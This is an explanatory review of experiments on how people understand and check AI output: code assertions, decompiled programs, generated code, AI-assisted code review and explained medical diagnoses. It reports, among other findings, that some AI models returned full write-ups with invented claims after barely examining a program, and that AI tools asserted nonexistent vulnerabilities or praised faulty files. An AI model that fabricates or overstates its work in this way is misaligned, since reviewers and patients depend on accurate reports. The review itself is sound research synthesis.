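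The think-aloud sessions support this explanation only indirectly, because these programmers caught most of the mistakes. The paper's totals imply that they recognised about 24 of the 30 incorrect assertions, or 80%. In the survey, accuracy on incorrect assertions for the same five functions averaged 49%. Talking through their reasoning in front of a researcher may have made people more careful, and all the comments in these sessions were exact. When they went wrong, they had often relied on a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong. They used this kind of intuition in 12 responses, 7 of which were mistaken.

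Programmers also did not accept everything that looked plausible. For a function called match_parens, 82% of survey participants recognised that the incorrect assertion was wrong, but only 18% accepted the correct one. On average, only about 14 people judged each assertion, so the figures for single functions are rough.

Programmers may judge code better if a tool supplies the test case. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a tool that has a language model write several candidate programs and a set of test cases. It runs the programs, picks a case on which they give different results, and asks the user whether the result shown is right. For the shared-elements problem, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user can answer without reading any code. In a study of 15 programmers, participants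 judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, according to Lahiri. However, TiCoder can only reveal a mistake if it makes the candidate programs' results differ.

### Short functions and older models

The functions in the experiment were short, and a single assertion could mostly describe what each one did, so understanding them is a different task from understanding a larger program. The survey also told programmers which line to judge, whereas a code reviewer has to decide where to look.

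GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models. Kaufman and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer ones because they studied human understanding rather than the models' abilities. That is plausible, but newer models may make different mistakes, and the experiment did not test how easily people would notice those.

More recent models still make mistakes when they write harder checks. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the description of a programming problem and a C program that solved it incorrectly, without saying that the program was wrong. They asked each model for a formal specification, a detailed set of conditions that software can try to prove about a program. If the specification matches the description, the faulty program should fail to meet it. The researchers' tests classed GPT-5.5's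 specifications as faithful for 26% of 903 faulty programs, and the other two models' specifications as faithful for 24% and 25%. These figures may understate what the models can do, because the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes and some of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complex for the tests to classify.

In 33 cases, the faulty program passed GPT-5.5's specification. In 27 of these, Wang and colleagues found that the model had followed the program's mistake instead of the description. A programmer who compared such a specification with the code clause by clause would find that the two matched.

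## Reading unfamiliar programs with an AI's help

The programmers who judged assertions saw a short function and a description of what it should do. People often have to understand much longer programs without a description, and they may ask an AI to explain them. Experimental results seem to conflict on whether this improves people's understanding. In one experiment, novices made sense of difficult code faster with an AI's help. In others, people who let an AI write their code understood it less well than people who wrote their own.

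### Analysing compiled programs

Software companies usually distribute programs as compiled machine instructions, without the names and comments the programmers wrote. Decompilation turns these instructions back into something like source code, but with placeholder names, so an analyst still has to work out what each part is for. Security analysts do this to study malware or look for weaknesses in software whose source code they can't get.

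*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, early 2026) reported an experiment with 24 experts and 24 novices. The experts had six years of experience on average, and the novices had two. Each person analysed two compiled programs of 26 functions, one with AI features and one without. They could read the code but not run it. The AI could summarise a function, suggest names, identify standard algorithms, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions in a chat. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, and most people used them through ready-made commands.

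Afterwards they wrote up how an attacker could read a secret file. One of the programs, Secrets, is a file manager that encrypts its users' files. A write-up earned a point for each of seven facts, such as that the program derives its encryption keys in a flawed way, or that one command lets users read files outside their own folder. Two of the seven points were for naming the standard algorithms AES and DJB2. A fully correct solution earned an eighth point. Two researchers graded the write-ups separately and gave the same score to 82 of the 96.

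Basque and colleagues divided each score by the minutes the person spent and called the result the understanding rate. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the AI and 0.07 with it, which they reported as a 98.55% improvement (p = .03). The novices' rate with the AI did not differ significantly from the experts' rate, but the groups were too small for this to show that the two were equal. Experts improved only slightly with the AI, and not significantly.

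The novices' gain is probably real, but the measure overstates it. It is a rate, which can rise because people understand more or because they stop sooner. Someone who scores 2 points in 20 minutes has a higher rate than someone who scores 7 points in 90 minutes, but understands much less of the program. The grading also gave points for what the AI did especially well. Five of the 14 facts across the two programs were names of standard algorithms, and the AI accurately named 85% of the functions that implement such algorithms, compared with 66% for people. A novice could earn those points by repeating the AI's label. The label is still useful, because an analyst who knows that a function decodes Base64, a common text format, can skip it and read something else. One novice described saving time this way.

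Experts also saved time on standard algorithms, working up to 2.4 times faster according to the paper's abstract. But on two functions with custom logic, experts with the AI took at least three times as long as those without it. Basque and colleagues suggest that experts were spending the time they had saved on the harder parts. The AI's accounts of those parts may also have been less helpful. On functions that did not implement a standard algorithm, 57% of the AI's names were accurate, compared with 65% of people's, though the difference was not statistically significant.

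### Where the AI led analysts astray

The other program, RPC, is a server that carries out commands sent over a network. Its real weakness is that it generates a password from the current time, so an attacker can guess the password. Three participants instead reported a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. RPC has no such fault. All three had asked the AI to look for vulnerabilities, and it had suggested one, in a different function each time. The AI's suggestions changed what they believed about the program and where they looked. They spent at least 231% more time than average on those functions.

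Such a claim takes a lot of work to disprove. An analyst can confirm a buffer overflow with one input that triggers it, but ruling it out by reading alone requires following every route by which data could reach the buffer. People who used the vulnerability search more tended to have lower understanding scores, but participants used it only 34 times in all, and those who were already lost may have been more likely to try it.

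Basque and colleagues found at least one misunderstanding in 20 of the 96 write-ups, ten by people with the AI and ten by people without it, so the three invented buffer overflows do not mean that the AI made people more confused overall. According to a summary on the website of EURECOM, a French research institute where one of the researchers works, the AI led to false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions, but the paper traces only the three overflows to it.

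The AI also produced many names and comments that did little for understanding. Experts averaged 84 names, comments and data types per program with the AI and 54 without it, while novices averaged 67 and 41. People who added more of these by hand tended to understand the program better, but the number the AI added was unrelated to understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to a hypothesis about what the function does. Understanding could also come first, since a function is easier to name once one has understood it. Reading the AI's summary of a function and then renaming the function by hand looked promising, since people who did this more often had higher understanding rates.

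The paper also concludes, from indirect evidence, that the AI performs worse on functions of more than 40 lines. The ten people with the highest understanding rates consulted the AI about large functions half as often as the ten with the lowest, and asked fewer questions about each function. But nine of the bottom ten were novices, who may have asked repeatedly because they were stuck. One expert did admit to relying on the AI too much and missing important details as a result.

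Newer models can analyse both programs without a human. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same two programs and graded their write-ups on the same seven facts. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 points on RPC and 6.0 on Secrets, while the ten best human analysts on each program averaged 6.7 and 5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well as GPT-5.5 Pro. These three models took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets for the human analysts.

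Weaker models sometimes failed in a way that a novice would find hard to notice. In 12 of the 17 attempts that scored zero, the model had barely looked at the program but still returned a full write-up with invented claims. All 12 attempts came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

With an AI's help, an analyst can now get an excellent account of a small program in a few minutes. The score that account earns doesn't show how much the analyst understands, because it would be the same even if the analyst couldn't explain any of the write-up.

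### Finding errors in one's own code and in generated code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested what people know about code once the AI is no longer available. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers who knew some Java. The three tasks were small, such as writing a method that converts a percentage into a grade. Each person solved one task by hand and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The chatbot ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, with its reasoning mode turned off. Every solution had to pass a set of tests.

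The researchers then planted four errors in each solution, for example by turning a plus into a minus or changing a condition. For the third task, they planted five errors in code the participant had never seen. Participants did not know they would have to search for errors, so they had no special reason to study the code.

| Code | Errors found | Average search time | Estimated time per error found | Share of found errors they spotted from memory |
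|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s | 59.3% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s | 34.3% |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s | not applicable |

Participants were about 20% faster on code they had written by hand than on code they had produced with the chatbot, and found 11% more of the errors. They missed 11.5% of the errors in their own code and 20% in the chatbot's, about 1.7 times as many. The difference in time per error was only just significant (p = .043), while the advantage of both kinds of code over unseen code was much clearer.

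The chatbot cut average programming time from almost 25 minutes to 14 and a half, and added only half a minute to later searching. For tasks this small, using it was worthwhile unless a missed error would have been serious.

Much of the advantage of handwritten code came from memory. Participants said they had recognised more than half of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original. Such memory helps when someone later breaks working code, but it helps less with a mistake that was there from the start, since the programmer would remember the mistake as part of the code. Participants also searched for errors in the same session in which they wrote the code, and their memory of it would presumably fade over the following months.

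Comprehension varied with how people had used the chatbot. Participants took longer to find each error when more of their final code came from the chatbot, and when they had copied more of the task description into their prompts instead of rephrasing it. The slowdown was even larger when they had done both. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and weaker programmers may simply have copied more. Participants who rated themselves as more skilled with language models were also slower, so practice with the tools does not seem to have protected them.

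### Learning from errors

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with the assistant did significantly worse on the quiz (p = .010). Anthropic, which supported the research, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. People with the assistant were about two minutes faster, but this difference was not significant. All of them finished the second task, while four people without the assistant did not.

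The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants similarly said they knew where to look for the planted mistakes because of mistakes they had made themselves earlier.

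From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the people who had the assistant into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
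| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people who had no AI. The groups are tiny, and their members chose how to work, so the more curious or more capable programmers may have ended up in the last three rows. Still, those who had the assistant repeatedly fix their code scored lowest and were also the slowest, so delegating did not save them time.

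Coding agents, which edit a program directly, leave people even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a browser game. Some used an agent based on GPT-4.1, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets of code. The students with the agent produced better games but scored much lower on questions about their own code, even though the agent had summarised its edits and let them review each one. Agent users who approved changes file by file understood more than those who let changes through automatically, but they also knew more about web programming beforehand, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. However, Balepur and colleagues did not find that agent users did worse on questions about how the game would behave if a given piece of code were changed.

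### Why the AI helped in one case and not the other

The AI replaced different kinds of work in these experiments. Without it, Basque and colleagues' novices faced hundreds of lines of decompiled code with meaningless names, and many would have run out of patience before they reached the important parts. A summary gave them somewhere to start. Without AI, the people in the other experiments would have written the code themselves, which requires deciding what it should do at each step. When an AI makes those decisions, people no longer have to think about them.

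The experiments also measured different things. The novices got credit for what they could report after working with the AI, including facts it had told them. Shen and Tamkin tested what people could do once they no longer had the AI. A person could do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants understood the chatbot's code less well than their own but much better than code they had never seen. This shows that someone who prompts, reads and corrects an AI comes away with partial knowledge of the result. The comparison with unseen code doesn't show that the chatbot taught them anything, because they had also spent a quarter of an hour working on the chatbot task and only a few minutes reading the description of the task for the unseen code.

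What people use the AI for probably matters more than whether the code is familiar. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to a web application they did not know. With GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, the students worked faster and passed more tests, but understood the application no better than they had without it (p = .59). The lack of improvement is more telling because everyone worked without Copilot first, and so should have known the application better by the time they used it. But with 15 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. After writing code, the students who understood the application best went straight back to inspecting code 4.7 times as often as those who understood it least.

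### Noticing a wrong interpretation later

None of these experiments gave people a false explanation of a program and measured whether they caught it. Basque and colleagues' scores are a poor guide to this ability because the grading awarded points for correct statements without deducting any for false ones. A write-up that described a nonexistent buffer overflow could still score well. A novice who has relied on an AI's summaries to understand a program has little except those summaries to check the next one against. If the AI has mislabelled a function, the novice may misinterpret everything that depends on it. Running the program and watching what it does would help by providing independent evidence, but the experiment did not allow this.

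People who generate code risk never learning enough to recognize a wrong account of it. Suppose the office manager's colleague had written the archive program by hand. He might have had to decide what should happen when a copy fails, and if a chatbot later told him the originals were safe, he would have had some chance of remembering that they were not. If he had generated the program and checked only that it ran, he might never have considered failed copies, and he would have been nearly as dependent on the chatbot's account as she was.

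People have some sense of how well they understand generated code. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, those who rated their understanding higher also found errors faster, whereas the programmers who judged assertions were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. But 18 of 33 participants rated their understanding of the generated code and their own code equally. They also tested the generated code about as much as the code they had written, so they did not use the time they had saved for extra checks. Ten admitted that they had checked it only superficially, including one who said that once the tests had passed, the rest was "a problem for my future self".

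## Where code reviewers look after an AI has commented

On many software teams, a colleague reviews a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, and comments on particular lines. The programmer revises the change, and the colleague approves or rejects it. An AI can now comment before the colleague starts reading. Even if all its comments are correct, they can harm the review, for instance by drawing the colleague's attention to a clumsy variable name in one file and away from a security hole in another.

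Reviewers' attention is uneven even without AI. Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes an experiment in which bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected than bugs in the last. In the paper's own data on 330,343 pull requests, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7% with each additional file. This pattern suggests that reviewers give each file less attention in large changes, although a file without comments may have been read and found correct.

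### Reviewing with GPT-4's comments

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on how AI comments affect a review. The researchers planted 48 faults, from misleading documentation to logic errors, in small Java and Python programs. Then 29 professional developers completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In one condition, developers worked unaided. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, delete or add to. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers had written this review themselves but told participants that it was generated automatically.

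| | Unaided | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Provided issues that the reviewer kept (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
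| Time per review (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised in each review. They tended to comment on the places it had marked, while unaided reviewers of the same program commented on more varied places. In one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that no one else in their group had mentioned, compared with three such issues from the three reviewers who had GPT-4's comments.

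Some of this convergence was inevitable. Everyone who reviewed a given program with GPT-4's help received the same comments, so keeping them made the reviews overlap, even if each person searched the rest of the code as carefully as before. The number of lines covered by a single review did not differ significantly between conditions. Reviewers also still looked for problems of their own. Excluding the provided issues they kept, they reported about 4.7 issues per review with GPT-4 and 5.6 with the complete review, compared with 7.7 unaided, and they would presumably have found some of the provided issues themselves.

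The results for planted faults are more worrying. GPT-4's reviews already identified 42% of these faults on average, yet the final reviews contained no more of them than the unaided ones did. Unaided reviewers found half of all the faults. If reviewers with GPT-4's comments had kept its 42% and found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI's comments biased the search. But GPT-4 may have identified mostly easy faults that people would have found anyway, leaving the hard ones. The sample was also small, so although the estimated effect of GPT-4 was almost exactly zero, the margin of error runs from halving the odds of finding a fault to doubling them.

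GPT-4 helped reviewers report more minor issues. Two outside developers rated the issues' severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted faults an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional issues an average of 1.6. One of GPT-4's comments suggested explaining some conditions in code that was already fairly clear. But GPT-4 missed a critical bug in another program, which converts numbers to other bases and used base 8 for hexadecimal instead of base 16. A reviewer who overlooks such a bug because the AI did not flag it makes an omission error, as Skitka's students did when their automated aid gave no alert.

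Reviewers took longer on average when they had an AI review, though not significantly so. They probably needed the extra time to read each comment and check it against the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar delay in a randomised trial at Meta. Reviewers who saw AI-written fixes took longer because they felt responsible for checking them, and the delay disappeared when the tool collapsed the fixes by default.

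An earlier experiment suggests that a comment does not always narrow a reviewer's search. Researchers expected reviewers who saw an existing comment about one bug to overlook other types of defect, but *First Come First Served* (2022) reports that the reviewers did not. However, a single comment leaves most of the search to the reviewer, while the nine or so comments that GPT-4 writes can look like a finished review.

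### What people catch that the AI misses

AI reviewers newer than GPT-4 also overlook things that people notice. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied agent instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to work on a project, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. Ordinary software tests cannot show whether these instructions are true or sensible, so their quality depends heavily on review.

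The researchers found 139 pull requests in which an AI had written an instruction file and both people and AI had reviewed it. In 109 of these, or 78%, a person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI had missed. Across all the reviews they studied, people and AI also tended to look for different faults:

| What the comment questioned | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
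|---|---|---|
| Missing content | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| Factual accuracy | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Whether the rule should exist at all | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Spelling, formatting or structure | 2.8% | 19.0% |

One AI reviewer caught the misspelling "multpile". A human reviewer on another project noticed that the instructions described a folder that did not exist.

The 78% shows that people still found other problems after an AI had commented. It doesn't show whether they would have found more without the AI, or how often the AI caught something they missed. The table may also overstate how differently people and the AI would review a file on their own, because someone who sees that an AI has already pointed out a typo has no reason to repeat it.

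Yang and colleagues then asked three current coding agents to review the files with access to the whole project. The agents raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. These figures leave out any valid concerns that only the agents raised. Such tools do much better on ordinary code, where the strongest found 73–77% of known issues on one benchmark. In one case an agent praised an instruction file for its correct folder structure, although a person had objected that the file referred to a folder that did not exist. Praise like this may be worse than no comment, since it gives the next reader a reason not to check the file.

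In a third of the 2,870 pull requests, reviewers commented on other parts of the change but not on the instruction file. Most of these files came with code or other material, which may have taken up the reviewers' time.

### Looking longer at labelled code

A label can attract attention even if it doesn't identify a fault. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, though people had written all the code. Other participants saw the same passages unlabelled, so the researchers could compare how people read identical code with and without the label.

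Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label made little difference for very short or simple passages, but added about 5 seconds for one six-line passage and 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex 25-line one. Their eye movements stayed the same length. Short movements usually mean close reading and long ones mean skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

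That conclusion is based on a narrow measure of thoroughness. Someone who rereads a difficult condition three times may understand it better even if their eyes move the same way each time. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure whether people found them. The reason for the extra time is also uncertain. Each label highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and some participants went back and forth between the prompt and the code. They may have been checking one against the other without being particularly suspicious of AI.

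The researchers analysed looking times only for the passages that could carry a label, so the results don't show whether reviewers took the extra seconds from the rest of the file.

### Steering attention on purpose

In July 2026, researchers at Meta described a system that deliberately directs reviewers to a few parts of a change (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026, *From Code Review to Code Critique*). Its Spotlight component uses a language model to propose regions that deserve scrutiny, then checks each proposal, including whether the claimed problem is real and worth acting on. It ranks the remaining regions by severity and shows reviewers the top few with reasons. Spotlight favours errors, security and performance over style because Meta's existing AI reviewer focused on the wrong issues. Only 2% of that reviewer's comments concerned security, compared with 19% of human comments.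 The human sample was limited to comments that had led to code changes, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

The argument for steering reviewers is that they cannot read everything carefully. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Far more agreed than disagreed that they struggled to keep up with reviews, and 47% of those asked said that changes were too large at least half the time. If reviewers must skip something, choosing where to look for a reason should work better than going in alphabetical order. Another Meta team, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), tested this idea on changes that had caused real outages in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*. They highlighted the two blocks of code that their model weighted most heavily. The highlights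 covered the lines responsible 54% of the time, but made up only 26% of the changed lines on average.

The argument against steering is that people may stop reading what is not marked. In the other 46% of cases, a reviewer who read only the highlights would have missed the cause of the outage. Spotlight's coverage was much lower. On 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a problem, one of its top five regions contained that problem 9.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the existing AI reviewer. Spotlight may also have found real problems that the human reviewers missed, but this test would not count them.

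Many developers let AI comments guide them but doubt that the comments are complete. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 57% had used AI comments to understand a change or guide their attention, and 54% said that such comments missed important issues at least half the time. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

Meta also lets some changes skip advance review by a colleague. An author can approve their own change if Spotlight marks nothing and a separate check finds that the code closely matches what the author asked for. But a lack of comments from Spotlight is weak evidence that a change is safe. In the test on changes with known problems, it detected the need for a comment in only 58%, which implies that it marked nothing in about 42%. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to a self-reviewed change so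 far. Developers later reversed 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. That is about twice the usual rate, which the researchers call slightly elevated, even though these changes had passed the checks for skipping review. They don't give the number of reversals, so the difference could be due to chance, and the teams had volunteered for the trial.

### Counting the faults outside the marks

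Whether steering helps depends on how many faults lie outside the marked regions and how many of those faults reviewers still find. Suppose that reviewers normally find half of all faults, and that marks raise this to 80% within the marked regions. If those regions contain 54% of the faults, steering helps as long as reviewers still find more than about 15% of the others. If the regions contain only 10% of the faults, reviewers must still find more than about 47% of the others, so even a slight loss of attention to the rest of the code would cancel the benefit.

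Researchers could measure this directly by planting faults inside and outside the regions that an AI marks, showing the marks to a random half of the reviewers, and giving everyone the same amount of time. They would then compare how often the two groups found the faults outside the marked regions. If the group that saw the marks found fewer, the difference would be the number of omission errors that steering caused, and researchers could weigh it against the extra faults that group found inside the marked regions.

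None of the studies above reports this comparison. Tufano and colleagues came closest, since they knew which planted faults GPT-4 had named. Their published data could show whether reviewers found the unnamed faults less often with GPT-4's comments than without them, although 24 reviews per condition may be too few for a clear answer. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still listed controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in reviewing AI-written changes as future work.

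Recording where people look would help explain the result. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer has looked at and for how long. The prototype could show reviewers which regions they had not viewed, whether or not an AI had marked them. But a reviewer can look at a faulty line without noticing the fault, so researchers would still have to count the faults people find.

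## AI explanations in medical diagnosis

Someone who photographs a mole and asks an AI whether it is cancer can't test the answer as a code reviewer can test an AI's comment by running the program, and may have only the AI's explanation to judge it by. Three large experiments tested whether such explanations help people use medical advice, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) found that explanations amplified an AI's errors for lay people but not for physicians. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped medical students when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks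 and colleagues, 2026) reported that step-by-step explanations raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points.

Part of the conflict disappears once the comparisons match. The 12.2 points are the difference between radiologists with explained advice and radiologists with no AI at all, so they include the value of the advice itself. This table compares explained advice with unexplained advice in every case:

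| People | Task | AI answers that were right | Effect of a written explanation on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 623 lay people | Tell melanoma from a harmless mole | 83% | +2.9 points (not significant) |
| 153 primary care physicians | Name a skin disease from a photo | about 79% | −8.1 points (not significant) |
| 257 medical students | Choose one of five drugs | 73% | +3.3 points |
| 101 radiologists | Name a disease from a scan and a short description | 75% unexplained, 80% explained | +7.2 points |

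### Larger gains and larger losses

The averages for lay people and students combine a gain and a loss. Xu and colleagues showed each lay person 12 photos, half of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and half of harmless moles. An image classifier that the researchers had trained was right about ten photos and wrong about two. Some people saw only its prediction and how confident it was. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced it, similar photos with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with people's judgements without the AI:

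| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. One would expect this if explanations made people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at judging it. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated that a wrong prediction lowered scores by 4.8 points more with a written explanation than without one (p = .035).

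The wrong explanations were hard for a lay person to fault. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a real warning sign of melanoma. GPT-4V rarely invented such signs, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. The researchers had given it the classifier's diagnosis and asked for reasons, so its explanations, like the one-sided arguments in the exam study, supported that diagnosis whether or not it was right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may also have encouraged a confident tone.

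Most of the improvement came from people mistaking fewer harmless moles for melanoma. With the AI's help, accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points. Since half the photos showed melanoma and the overall gain was 6.1 points, accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about one point.

Khanna and colleagues measured belief more finely. They asked medical students in Wuhan, in their fourth to sixth year, to read 15 short cases and divide 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right choice. The students then saw advice from GPT-4o, with its reasons for half of them, and could change their answers. The study measured accuracy as the percentage a student gave to the right drug, so a student could become less accurate without changing which drug they thought most likely to be right.

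When the AI was correct, students chose the correct drug 87.4% of the time without an explanation and 93.7% with one. When it was wrong, they chose the correct drug 14.3% of the time without an explanation and 9.4% with one. The effect depended on their initial choice. Among students who first chose the wrong drug and then received correct advice, the explanation raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. Among those who first chose the correct drug and then received wrong advice, it lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3%.

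Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because explanations increased the size of their revisions more after wrong advice than after right advice. But a student who already favours the right drug has little to revise when the AI agrees. Another of their measures avoids this problem by calculating how accurate a perfectly rational person would have to think the AI was to change their beliefs as much as the students did. Explanations raised this figure from 83.9% to 88.2% for right advice and from 75.8% to 79.2% for wrong advice, when the AI's true accuracy was about 73%. The increases are similar, so the students seem to have given all explained advice more weight, as the lay people did.

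### How accurate the AI must be for explanations to help

Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be the share of cases in which it is right, g the accuracy that an explanation adds in those cases, and l the accuracy that it costs in the others. The explanation raises average accuracy if

p × g > (1 − p) × l, or equivalently p > l / (g + l).

For the students, g is 6.3 and l is 4.9, so the break-even point is 4.9 / 11.2, or about 44%. For lay people, the written explanation added 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points compared with the bare prediction when the AI was right and subtracted 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it was wrong, so the break-even point is 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%. Both AIs' accuracy was well above these thresholds, so explanations raised average scores even though they lowered scores when the AI was wrong.

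The students' break-even point is lower partly because they chose the right drug only 14.3% of the time when wrong advice came without an explanation, so adding an explanation couldn't reduce that by much. A low break-even point can therefore reflect heavy reliance on the advice alone rather than good judgement about explanations.

These thresholds are rough. Combining the ends of the published confidence intervals for g and l gives thresholds for the students from 19% to 62%. For lay people, using the adjusted loss of 4.8 points instead of the raw 6.5 would lower the threshold to 50%. The calculation also assumes that g and l would stay the same if the AI became more or less accurate. But people who kept noticing mistakes would probably pay less attention to the AI's reasons, and people who rarely noticed mistakes might stop checking for them.

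The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If the errors that an explanation causes are k times as bad as the ones it prevents, the threshold becomes k × l / (g + k × l). At the accuracy the AIs had in these experiments, explanations would stop being worthwhile once k reached about 3.5 for the students and 3.7 for lay people. Overlooking a melanoma could easily be more than four times as bad as having a harmless mole examined. But an explanation can cause or prevent either kind of error, so k depends on which kind it mostly causes and which it mostly prevents.

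An AI can also be accurate on average but do badly on some types of cases. If a system correctly diagnoses 83% of all moles but only half of the unusual-looking ones, its written explanations would probably lower lay people's accuracy on the unusual ones.

### Whether expertise protects

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses from a photo, without any patient history. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and by 17.7 with the written explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 in favour of the explanation, so this is weak evidence that explanations made the AI less helpful to physicians.

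The AI's wrong predictions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu, who says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

This account is plausible, but the accuracy figures don't establish it. Physicians who are right about one photo in nine can't become much less accurate. Suppose a physician would have diagnosed a rash as eczema, the AI wrongly suggests Lyme disease, and the true diagnosis is pityriasis rosea. She is wrong whether or not she follows the AI. The lay people had only two options, so whenever they followed a wrong prediction, the other answer would have been right.

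A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only on cases that the AI also got right. Students were 6.7 percentage points more likely to be in this group (p = .037). The label has the same weakness as before, because a physician who ignored the AI would also count as deferential if she happened to be right only on those cases. Still, the difference suggests that experience makes people less ready to follow an AI.

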